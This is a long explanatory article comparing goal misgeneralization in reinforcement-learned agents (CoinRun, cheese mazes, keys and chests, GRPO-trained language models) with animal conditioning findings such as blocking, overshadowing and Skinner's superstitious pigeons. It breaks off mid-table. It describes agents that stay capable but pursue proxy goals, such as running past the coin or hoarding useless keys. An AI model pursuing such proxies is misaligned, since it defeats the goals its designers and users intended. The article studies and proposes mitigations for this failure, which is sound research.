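# Goal misgeneralization and animal learning: superstition, overshadowing, blocking and latent learning in reinforcement-learned AI

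## The two subjects and the learning rule they share

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers meant to teach. Researchers first demonstrated it in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. During training, some place, colour or event usually accompanies the reward, though it isn't what the designers meant to reward. An agent that learns to pursue this reward correlate scores as well as one that learned the intended goal, until the correlate and the intended goal no longer occur together.

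Since the time of Ivan Pavlov and Edward Thorndike, around 1900, animal psychologists have studied a closely related problem, which is how much an animal learns about each of several things that accompany food or a shock. The most influential answer is an equation that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Many of the algorithms that now train AI agents contain a similar equation, and this is the main reason to expect the animal findings to be relevant to machines.

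### Competence without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, an agent that had learned to fetch a coin at the end of a level still ran to the end when the coin was placed elsewhere. The paper's definition compares two rewards. The intended objective R is the reward used in training, and the behavioural objective R′ is the reward the agent appears to optimize in a new environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of R in the new environment because it still acts capably but pursues R′.

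They test whether an agent acts "capably" by comparing two probabilities. The agent hypothesis is that the path through the new environment, τ, comes from a goal-directed agent with some unknown reward function. The device hypothesis is that it comes from a "device", a policy with no goal. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and is now usually a neural network. Averaging over possible reward functions gives the path's probability under the agent hypothesis, and averaging over possible devices gives its probability under the device hypothesis. The case counts as goal misgeneralization if test reward is low and the observed paths are, on average, more probable under the agent hypothesis.

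*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds a condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Its running example distinguishes this failure from a loss of competence. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the bot and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included the rewards it had received. An agent moving at random would usually have ended with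 0 or 1.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. A better world model helps the agent make fewer mistakes in new environments. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralization is distinct from what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming, in which the designers reward behavior they did not want and the agent learns it. In the sphere environment the reward was correct, since only correct visits earned it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that real systems can have both faults, when the reward is imperfect and the agent also generalizes badly from it. An experiment on goal misgeneralization therefore has to start from a correct reward.

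Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it later. The correlation need not be perfect. In a gridworld (a simple game on a board of squares) that Shah and colleagues built, agents received +1 for collecting an apple, -1 for colliding with a monster, and nothing for collecting a shield, which protects against monsters. Agents that trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, even though their training had contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Agents that trained on 100-step episodes experienced stretches without monsters and generalized correctly.

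Neither precondition determines which of several correlated features an agent will learn to rely on. Langosco and colleagues attribute this to the "inductive biases" of the network and the algorithm, and expect the agent to learn the simpler or more frequently available proxy. Animal psychology has a more exact theory of which feature gets learned.

### Conditioning, contiguity and contingency

In Pavlovian conditioning, the experimenter presents a neutral stimulus together with one that naturally matters to the animal, such as food, until the neutral one evokes a response by itself. In *Classical Conditioning*, an essay first published in Dutch in 1980, Eelen (2018) recalls that Pavlov became interested because his dogs salivated when they saw and heard the man who brought the food. In later experiments, a lamp or a tone replaced the man, and a squirt of meat powder replaced the meal. The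 lamp is a cue, which for both animals and machines means any stimulus or input feature that a learner could use to predict reward or choose an action. The man was a compound, meaning several cues at once.

In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. Thorndike put cats in puzzle boxes and concluded that actions that lead to pleasant outcomes become more likely, which he called the "law of effect". *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces reinforcement learning back to this law. An AI agent that trains on reward is therefore an instrumental learner. Many such agents also contain a component that only predicts reward, much as Pavlov's dog learned to predict food.

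Early theorists assumed that contiguity, closeness in time between a cue or action and a reward, was enough for learning. Rescorla showed that animals are sensitive to contingency as well, the difference between how likely the reward is with the cue and how likely it is without:

ΔP = P(reward | cue) − P(reward | no cue)

Suppose a tone sounds on 50 of 100 trials. Food follows on 40 of the 50 trials with the tone and on 15 of the 50 without it, so ΔP = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If food instead follows on 40 of the 50 trials without the tone, the tone and the food still coincide 40 times, but ΔP drops to zero. In Rescorla's experiments with shocks, as Eelen recounts them, a cue with a ΔP of zero acquired no special meaning, and the animals came to fear the experimental chamber as a whole. When ΔP was negative, they behaved in a fairly relaxed way in the presence of the cue. The same formula applies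 to instrumental learning, with an action in place of the cue. *From helplessness to controllability* describes contiguity in terms of one conditional probability and contingency in terms of two.

*Reconceptualized Associative Learning* argues that the formula has no natural extension to continuous time. It also argues that the formula fails after the first reward, when the probability of reward is 1 for both the cue and the surroundings, even though animals can learn from a single experience. The paper recommends a measure from information theory instead. The continuous-time objection matters less for AI training, which mostly happens in discrete episodes.

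### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Rescorla himself doubted that animals count events and estimate probabilities. The rule he devised with Wagner needs only a running number for each cue:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the associative strength of cue i, which is how strongly the learner has learned to treat it as a predictor of the outcome, and ΔVᵢ is the change in that strength on one trial. The salience αᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how noticeable the cue is to this learner. β, also between 0 and 1, is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ is the greatest associative strength the outcome can support, and it is zero on trials where the outcome doesn't occur. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on the trial. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the actual outcome minus the outcome the learner expected from all the cues present.

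With a single cue, α = 0.6, β = 0.5 and λ = 100, the first three rewarded trials run as follows.

| Trial | Prediction error | Change in V | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 − 0 = 100 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 0.3 × 70 = 21 | 51 |
| 3 | 100 − 51 = 49 | 0.3 × 49 = 14.7 | 65.7 |

Each trial removes three tenths of the remaining error. After twenty trials V stands above 99.9 and further rewards teach almost nothing.

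The Rescorla–Wagner rule of 1972 differs from earlier rules only when cues appear together. Earlier rules computed the error for each cue separately, as λ − Vᵢ, whereas the 1972 rule uses one error for all the cues present. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a simulator for models of this kind, identify this shared error term as the decisive innovation. It makes the gain of a cue depend on the other cues present. An experiment that Eelen describes shows why psychologists needed it. Three groups of animals received cues A and B together, followed by a shock, equally often. One group also received B alone without a shock, another received B alone with a shock, and the third had no extra trials. Responding to A was strongest in the first group and weakest in the second. Separate errors would give the same V for A in every group, because A was paired with the shock equally often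 in all three.

The shared error also produces sensitivity to contingency without any counting. Treat the experimental chamber as a cue that is always present and return to the tone with ΔP = 0.5. On silent trials only the chamber can predict food, which comes 30% of the time, so its strength settles around 30. On tone trials chamber and tone together must reach 80, which leaves 50 for the tone, exactly λ × ΔP. (This assumes the same β on trials with and without food.)

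Dudhabhate and Costa list limitations of the rule, as an account of animal learning, that were apparent from the start. It does not represent time within a trial, and it cannot account for latent inhibition, the slower learning about a cue that the animal has often met without consequence. Later theories let salience change with experience, but they differ on the direction. Fixman and colleagues explain that in Nicholas Mackintosh's model animals attend more to cues that have predicted well, whereas in John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall's model they attend more to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. Experiments support both. Anyone who claims that animal learning predicts an AI system's behaviour should therefore state in advance which theory of animal learning they are using.

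### Where the error sits in AI training

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto carried the idea into computing in the 1980s with temporal-difference learning. The learner estimates the value V(s) of each situation s, which is the sum of rewards it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it computes

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where r is the reward just received and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on the future. Set γ to zero and the temporal-difference error δ is simply reward minus prediction. If V(s) is also a weighted sum of the cues present, the usual update changes each present cue's weight in proportion to δ, and that is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with other letters. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) cites a line of work going back to 1981 that realizes the rule in artificial neural networks.

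All this concerns prediction. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, distinguishes it from control, the search for a policy that maximizes expected reward. Policy-gradient methods tackle control directly. The agent samples an action, and the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of that action in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better things went than expected:

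advantage = reward obtained − baseline

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the standard method of this family and the one used to train Langosco and colleagues' agents. It limits how much the policy can change in one update. Its baseline comes from a second network, the critic, which learns values from its own prediction errors.

For a large language model the critic is expensive, since it is typically another model of comparable size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore replaced it with an average. In group relative policy optimization, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of answer i is

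Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer receives an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, every numerator is zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the gradient is zero both in this case and when every answer is wrong. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when rewards are equal, only the KL penalty, an optional term that holds the model close to an earlier version of itself, can still move the policy. *EP-GRPO* (2026) recorded this situation in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps in a GRPO run on competition mathematics with groups of eight, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

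The group mean estimates the reward to expect from a prompt given everything in it, relevant or not, much as ΣV does for a trial. But subtracting the two estimates has different effects. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, learning stops because the prediction is subtracted. Subtracting a baseline in a policy-gradient method leaves the average update unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the action. *DeepSeekMath* gives the baseline's purpose as reducing variance. Policy learning stops because the agent no longer tries worse actions.

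In a simple model, an agent chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and the probability p of choosing the better one is a logistic function of the summed weights of all cues present. The average change in each present cue's weight is then proportional to p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when the agent is guessing and 0.0099 when it succeeds 99 times in 100, so a cue introduced at that later stage gains weight at about a twenty-fifth of the speed. GRPO reduces this slowdown by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In large groups, the factor becomes the square root of p(1 − p), which falls only to about a fifth of its starting value.

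Cues compete here as they do in the animal rule, because p depends on all the cues together. The two rules differ when the cues together predict more reward than arrives. If two cues are trained separately until each predicts the full reward, and are then presented together with the same reward, ΣV is twice λ. The error is then negative, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule weakens both cues. In the small model, the factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so the policy does not weaken either cue.

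### The prediction, and what could break it

By either route, an animal or model should learn little about new cues once it fully predicts the reward or already earns it every time. In rats this is called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in the 1960s. Learning should resume if the reward changes, and Dudhabhate and Costa report that animals do learn about a new cue when the reward increases or decreases as the cue appears. A GRPO-trained model should differ from a rat here, because if every answer in a group earns the same reward, doubling that reward leaves every advantage at zero. The model can learn about the cue only if the answers earn different rewards.

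Several differences between rats and networks could make this expectation wrong, and the most obvious is the length of training. A rat sees perhaps hundreds of trials, while Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents for 3 million steps per stage. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this difference should not matter, because a cue can gain only as much strength as the remaining error allows. It does matter somewhat in the logistic model. There the summed weights keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so a cue added late can gain some influence if training lasts long enough.

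Representation is probably the more serious problem. The animal rule takes its list of cues and their saliences as given. A network that learns from pixels has to learn its features as it trains, and nobody can be sure beforehand that "coin" or "red" will be one of them. Brown and Young found that training on one feature could raise or lower the value of another, which a rule with a fixed list of separate cues does not allow.

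An animal updates after each trial, so one lucky coincidence can shape what it does next. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a training batch size of 1,024, and averaging over that many answers reduces the effect of any single coincidence.

Finally, AI systems have no evolved drives. Conditioning experiments mostly use biologically significant outcomes, and animals are predisposed to learn some associations over others. A rat, for example, associates sickness with a taste far more readily than with a light. A network trained in a maze has no such predispositions beyond those built into its architecture. What a language model learned in pre-training might play a similar part, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the same associations.

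### Predicting, explaining and redescribing

Because the two subjects differ in so many ways, it is easy to claim too much from a resemblance between them. An animal finding predicts an AI result if someone who knew the finding and the training set-up could have derived the result without seeing it, and if some reasonable rival account would have led them to expect something else. The finding explains the result if the same mechanism is at work in both. Establishing that takes an intervention, such as restoring the prediction error and checking whether learning about the neglected cue returns. A finding can predict a result without explaining it, because two different mechanisms can limit learning about a new cue in the same way.

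A term from animal learning merely redescribes an agent's behavior when only the name carries over. For example, someone might say that the end of the level overshadowed the coin for the agent that ran past it. In animal research, overshadowing means that a cue is learned less well in a compound than when trained alone. The claim therefore needs a comparison agent that trained with the coin as its only guide to the reward. Without that agent, the word adds nothing to the observation that the coin was ignored. A wrong prediction is more useful than a redescription because it at least shows where the two kinds of learner differ.

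Brown and Young come closest to fully predicting an agent's goals. Their model, partly inspired by Rescorla's work, describes those goals with a few numbers that change over training. It uses the training history to forecast which objects the agent will pursue in new mazes, including for types of training sequence it was not fitted to. They also found that existing values inhibit new ones, as blocking would suggest. However, they note that this finding fits gradient starvation too, a machine-learning account in which dominant features suppress the learning of others. Presenting two fully trained cues together seems to be a way to distinguish the accounts, because a shared prediction error should weaken both cues, whereas a learner that has run out of gradient should leave them unchanged.

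## CoinRun: an agent trained to fetch a coin that runs to the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin, which ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward. The game is part of Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, beside a wall. They trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, giving them only the pixels of the screen as input.

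For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random spot within the agent's reach. The agents still handled the hazards well, but with every random seed tried, they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. An agent that runs right will sometimes touch a coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition of goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues' paper does not specify how little reward counts as low, which makes a baseline of this kind useful.

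In this game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

In another environment, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, and in the test the agents went to that corner and ignored cheese that lay elsewhere. Here the researchers varied the training by placing the cheese at random within a square region at the top right, which they enlarged step by step from 1 to 16 squares on a side. Agents found more of the randomly placed cheese as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until it was quite large. (A variant of the maze sets colour against shape, though *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that shrinking the image for the agent hid one shape more often than the other.)

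In the keys-and-chests environment, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays at the top of the screen. The behaviour resembles sign-tracking, in which an animal approaches and handles the signal of a reward instead of going to where the reward arrives. However, a key is more than a signal, because the agent needs one to open each chest.

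### The environments as conditioning experiments

Each environment presented elements together as a compound during training and separated them in the test. A psychologist would usually also test each element alone and train comparison groups in which the elements did not occur together.

| Environment | Confounded in training | Never tested alone | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin, end wall, far-right position, running right | The coin, in a level with no end to run to | Agents trained in levels that have a coin but no end wall |
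| Cheese maze | Cheese, top-right corner | The cheese, in a maze with no way to the top right | Agents that start from several different squares |
| Keys and chests | Picking up keys, opening chests | Keys, in a maze with no chests | Agents trained with as many keys as chests |

The CoinRun agents were not tested with the coin alone, so they may have learned almost nothing about it, or they may have learned about it but favoured the end of the level when both were available. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic, the part of the agent that predicts reward, directly by comparing its predictions for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage, so the critic seems to have learned very little about the coin. The paper has no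 equivalent test for the actor, the part that chooses actions.

### A cue, a place or a response

"The agent learned to go right" could mean that it learned to approach a cue (the end wall), to reach a place (the far end of the level), or to make a response (pressing right).

Experimenters use a cross-shaped maze to test whether a rat has learned a place or a response. They train the rat to turn right from the south arm into the east arm for food, then start it from the north arm. A rat that learned the place goes to the east arm, while one that learned the response turns right again and ends up in the west arm. The CoinRun experiments include no such test. The agents always start at the left, so an agent that learned to run right behaves the same way as one that learned to reach the far end.

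To test whether the agents' goal was the wall, Langosco and colleagues made it permeable. The agents ran straight through it all 114 times they reached it. The critic's prediction, however, was highest just before they passed through, when they were touching the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies, even though they share the layers that process the image. In terms of animal learning, what the agents had learned to predict (Pavlovian learning) did not match what they had learned to do (instrumental learning). An experimenter who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agents' goal was the wall.

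The researchers take the result as evidence that the actor's goal was to move right. This evidence is weaker than the perfect score suggests, because every successful training episode ended at the coin, so the actor never had the chance to learn to stop at the wall or go back to it. An agent that used the wall as its cue might also have kept running because it had learned nothing else to do there. A mirror-image level, with the start at the right and the end wall at the left, would be a better test. An agent with a response habit would push against the right-hand edge, and one that approaches the wall would run left.

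The agent's behaviour in training cannot show which goal it learned. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as the set of all goals that fit what an agent did in training. In its CoinRun example, the set contains both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. By the same reasoning, it also contains touching the wall and moving as far right as possible.

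The formal comparison between goal-directed agents and devices doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agents are goal-directed either. Langosco and colleagues tested it in a small gridworld, on paths they scripted themselves. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. They report no such calculation for CoinRun, and they concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. A device that pressed right and jumped whenever something was in the way might look much like the trained agents.

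A response habit is easier to recognize when people can read the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent trained in a gridworld where the goal was always at the top right and the lava never moved. It solved that layout but got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck is not competently pursuing any goal. It had trained on only one layout, without the variety that produces robust skills.

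### Several goals in one network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that one of the cheese-maze agents had learned more than one goal. They studied a network from the original experiments that had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,200 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the path to it diverged from the path to the top-right corner. Networks that had trained with a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

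Three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was nearer the top-right corner, fewer steps from the fork in the path, or closer to the fork in a straight line. The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although only the steps should matter to an efficient planner. Animals also respond less to a stimulus the more it differs from the one they trained with, so a psychologist might have predicted that the agent would go for the cheese less often the farther it was from the top right. But any learner that generalizes by similarity would behave this way, so the match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

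Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations that cover the maze) in a layer about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

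These experiments show that the network represents where the cheese is, which is different from having the cheese as a goal. An agent that goes past the cheese may well have detected it. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, an online report on the same network, suggests where the failure arises. Many channels in the last convolutional layer indicate a direction to move in. When the cheese is in the training region, these directions lead to it, but when the cheese is elsewhere, they often lead to the top right instead.

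Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, reached a similar view using a simple environment where they could specify some goals explicitly but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often "inexplicable". They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. The three distances in the maze are such features, though they fail to predict almost a fifth of the choices. Psychologists can produce such behaviour deliberately with a conditional discrimination, in which one stimulus signals which of two others will lead to food. The maze agent's training never rewarded it for switching goals in this way, because the cheese was always in the corner region.

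*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a gridworld where it needed a key to open a door, and the agent always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, the key still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour, though it no longer had any use. This is close to the missing test of keys without chests. However, the language model presumably learned its associations with keys in pre-training, so the result is weak evidence about what an agent learns from reward in a maze.

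### Why average reward tolerates a proxy

Displacing the coin in a small share of levels was enough to change what the CoinRun agents learned. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as such levels become rarer. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall more than some amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal. In all other levels, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also pursues the true goal perfectly. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels.

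Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops some margin ε short of the maximum. The paper's first theorem, which assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1, states that if α is no larger than ε, there is a policy within this margin that pursues the proxy in every level and falls more than βC short of the best possible average return at deployment. The policy is within the margin because it loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

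For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and training that is accurate only to 0.01 can't rule it out. If the cheese is away from the corner in every maze at deployment, and the agent loses more than 0.5 each time it ignores the cheese, its average loss is also more than 0.5. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on inductive biases, which the theorem doesn't model.

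The paper's remedy is to train on regret, which is the best return anyone could achieve in a level minus the return the agent achieves. Under this objective, called minimax expected regret, an adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. The second theorem states that a policy within ε of the optimum on this objective also achieves a return within ε of the best possible at deployment. This follows because the adversary could have selected the deployment levels.

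The guarantee assumes that the adversary can choose from all the levels that could occur at deployment, that the reward is correct even in rare levels, and that the agent can observe which level it is in, although a weaker guarantee holds if it can't. Regret matters because an adversary that simply minimizes the agent's return will look for impossible levels. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary on cheese mazes, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable under most training mixtures. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, offers a different remedy, in which the agent learns several hypotheses about the reward instead of one.

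Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theory in three small gridworlds, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of training. Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization in the corner maze and in keys and chests until the share reached about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. All the regret-based methods solved the corner maze at 1%. The most flexible method, ACCEL, edits high-regret levels to make similar ones. When the researchers gave it exact regret values, it avoided goal misgeneralization in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share they tested.

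In practice the best possible return is unknown, so ACCEL has to estimate regret from the highest score so far in each level. With this estimate, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. High scores in the distinguishing levels were hard to reach by chance, so ACCEL underestimated the regret there. The adversary also failed when the share of distinguishing levels was zero, unless its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

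The researchers also used the dish maze to vary a cue's salience. The dish normally appeared in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in one. When each had one channel, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. Giving the dish extra channels made ordinary training much more likely to fail. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts the direction of this effect, because a more salient cue gains strength faster.

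### Breaking a correlation in animals and machines

In discrimination training, an experimenter rewards an animal when one cue is present but not when another is. Moving the coin has the same effect, because the agent now earns a reward for reaching the coin away from the end wall and nothing for reaching the wall without the coin. In the three-group experiment that Eelen described, animals responded most to cue A if they had also received cue B alone without a shock. The fact that moving the coin helps fits that finding, though almost any theory of learning would predict it.

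Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents only on distinguishing levels, and these agents reached the highest returns on such levels. The cheese is therefore easy enough to learn about when the corner is no guide to it. But these agents received discrimination training rather than training with the cheese alone, because their mazes still had a corner, which was usually empty. Their success therefore doesn't show that the corner overshadowed the cheese in ordinary training.

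The Rescorla–Wagner rule also predicts how the effect should depend on the share of distinguishing levels. Suppose that coin and end have trained together until each has a strength of 50, with λ = 100 and a learning rate αβ of 0.3 (here α is salience, not the share of levels). Suppose also that each level with a displaced coin gives one rewarded encounter with the coin alone and one unrewarded encounter with the end alone. The first such level changes the strengths as follows:

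coin: 50 + 0.3 × (100 − 50) = 65

end: 50 + 0.3 × (0 − 50) = 35

The sum is still 100, so ordinary levels in between cause no learning. Each further displaced coin removes three tenths of the end's remaining strength, which is below 2 after ten. Reaching that point takes about 500 levels if 2% of them have a displaced coin, and about 10,000 if 0.1% do. By this rule, any share of displaced coins is eventually enough, but a smaller share takes longer.

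The gridworld results partly agree with this. In the dish maze, agents given ordinary training with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped failing when the researchers trained them beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, extra training brought diminishing returns, and even after 1.5 billion steps the agents did not match those trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million. This doesn't refute the rule, because a share ten times smaller should need ten times as many steps, or more than 2 billion.

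There is reason to expect machines to learn more slowly than the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts. The rule implies that learning is fastest when the prediction is most wrong, whereas in the simple logistic model of a policy, an agent that turns towards displaced cheese only once in 100 attempts learns from such mazes about a twenty-fifth as fast as an agent that guesses, because it rarely tries the path that leads to the cheese.

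This difference may help explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun while the corner maze needed about 10%. An agent that runs right often touches a displaced coin by accident and receives the reward, whereas an agent heading for the corner of a maze may never come near the cheese. The two environments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. A more direct test would give two groups of agents the same number of distinguishing levels, one group at the start of training and the other after the proxy is well established. If the policy model is right, the late group should need far more of these levels to correct its goal.

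## Reward that does not depend on behaviour: Skinner's pigeons and language models trained on random reward

The CoinRun agents had to do something to earn their reward. *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, published in 1948 by the American psychologist B. F. Skinner, describes an experiment in which hungry pigeons received food whatever they did. Most of them still developed a habit, as if they were working for the food. Skinner proposed that a reward strengthens whatever behaviour it happens to follow. If he was right, and the same is true of machines, chance could determine part of what an AI agent learns. Researchers have since run a similar experiment on language models by rewarding answers at random, and some of the models got better at mathematics.

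### Food by the clock

Skinner kept eight pigeons at 75% of their normal weight. For a few minutes each day, he put each bird in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds and left it there for five. Six birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly in counting them. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements had been noticeable before the clock started.

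Skinner's account is the original case of adventitious reinforcement, the strengthening of a behaviour by a reward that followed it by accident. The bird becomes a little more likely to repeat whatever it was doing when the hopper appeared. If the next feeding comes before that tendency fades, the bird will probably be making the same movement, and the food will strengthen it further. The movement is strengthened only because food closely follows it (contiguity), since the contingency between any movement and the food is zero. The account also implies that short intervals between feedings should work best. Shortly after eating, a pigeon is usually still near the hopper, so two feedings close together are likely to reward similar movements, and there is less time for unrewarded repetitions to weaken the habit. An interval of one minute was in fact much less effective than 15 seconds, although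 an established habit could survive intervals of two minutes.

One of Skinner's pigeons had a habit of making a hopping step to the side. After Skinner switched off the clock that delivered food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when the food did. When he extinguished it a second time and restarted the clock, the bird began walking around the cage instead, apparently because food had by chance followed walking several times. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* that the record of this bird's hops is the only quantitative data in Skinner's paper.

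### What the pigeons had in common

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons and observed them much more closely. Food came every 12 seconds, or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds, while an observer pressed buttons to record what the bird was doing at each moment. After dozens of sessions, the birds showed two kinds of behaviour between feedings. "Interim activities", such as turning, flapping the wings or pecking the floor, occurred early in the interval and varied from bird to bird. A "terminal response" began later and continued until the food arrived. In all four birds, this response eventually became pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

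The interim activities are hard to explain by accidental reward, because they rarely occurred close to a feeding. Staddon and Simmelhag suspect that some of Skinner's rituals were interim activities, since these can be much more striking than the terminal response. The way the pecking began is even harder to explain. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly held their heads in the feeder opening, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. By Skinner's reasoning, the food should have strengthened this behaviour, but pecking abruptly replaced it. In one bird the change came between the seventh and eighth sessions, although that bird had not pecked the wall in any earlier session. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result a direct contradiction of the contiguity account.

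Staddon and Simmelhag considered an alternative explanation, stimulus substitution, which is a principle from Pavlovian conditioning. The time since the last feeding comes to signal food, and the signal then evokes the same response as food, which in pigeons is pecking. They did not think this could explain every case, and the next major study supported their view. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) reported nine experiments in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, most with food every 15 seconds, and at first saw no pecking of the wall. Their birds walked away from the hopper after eating, then returned to the wall around it, where they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side, swung their necks and bumped the wall with their breasts. This pattern appeared within the first two sessions and was nearly the same in every bird. A little pecking emerged in a different strain of pigeon and in birds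 trained for 50 sessions.

Four of the experiments tested accidental reinforcement directly, with four birds in each.

| What the experimenters did | What accidental reinforcement predicts | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck and two to turn, then made the food free | The trained habit persists, because food keeps following it | The habit faded quickly and wall-directed behaviour replaced it |
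| Stopped the food for 12 sessions, then restarted it | New accidents often select a new habit | The same behaviour returned |
| Gave food for staying near the hopper | Wall-directed behaviour increases sharply | It did not increase consistently |
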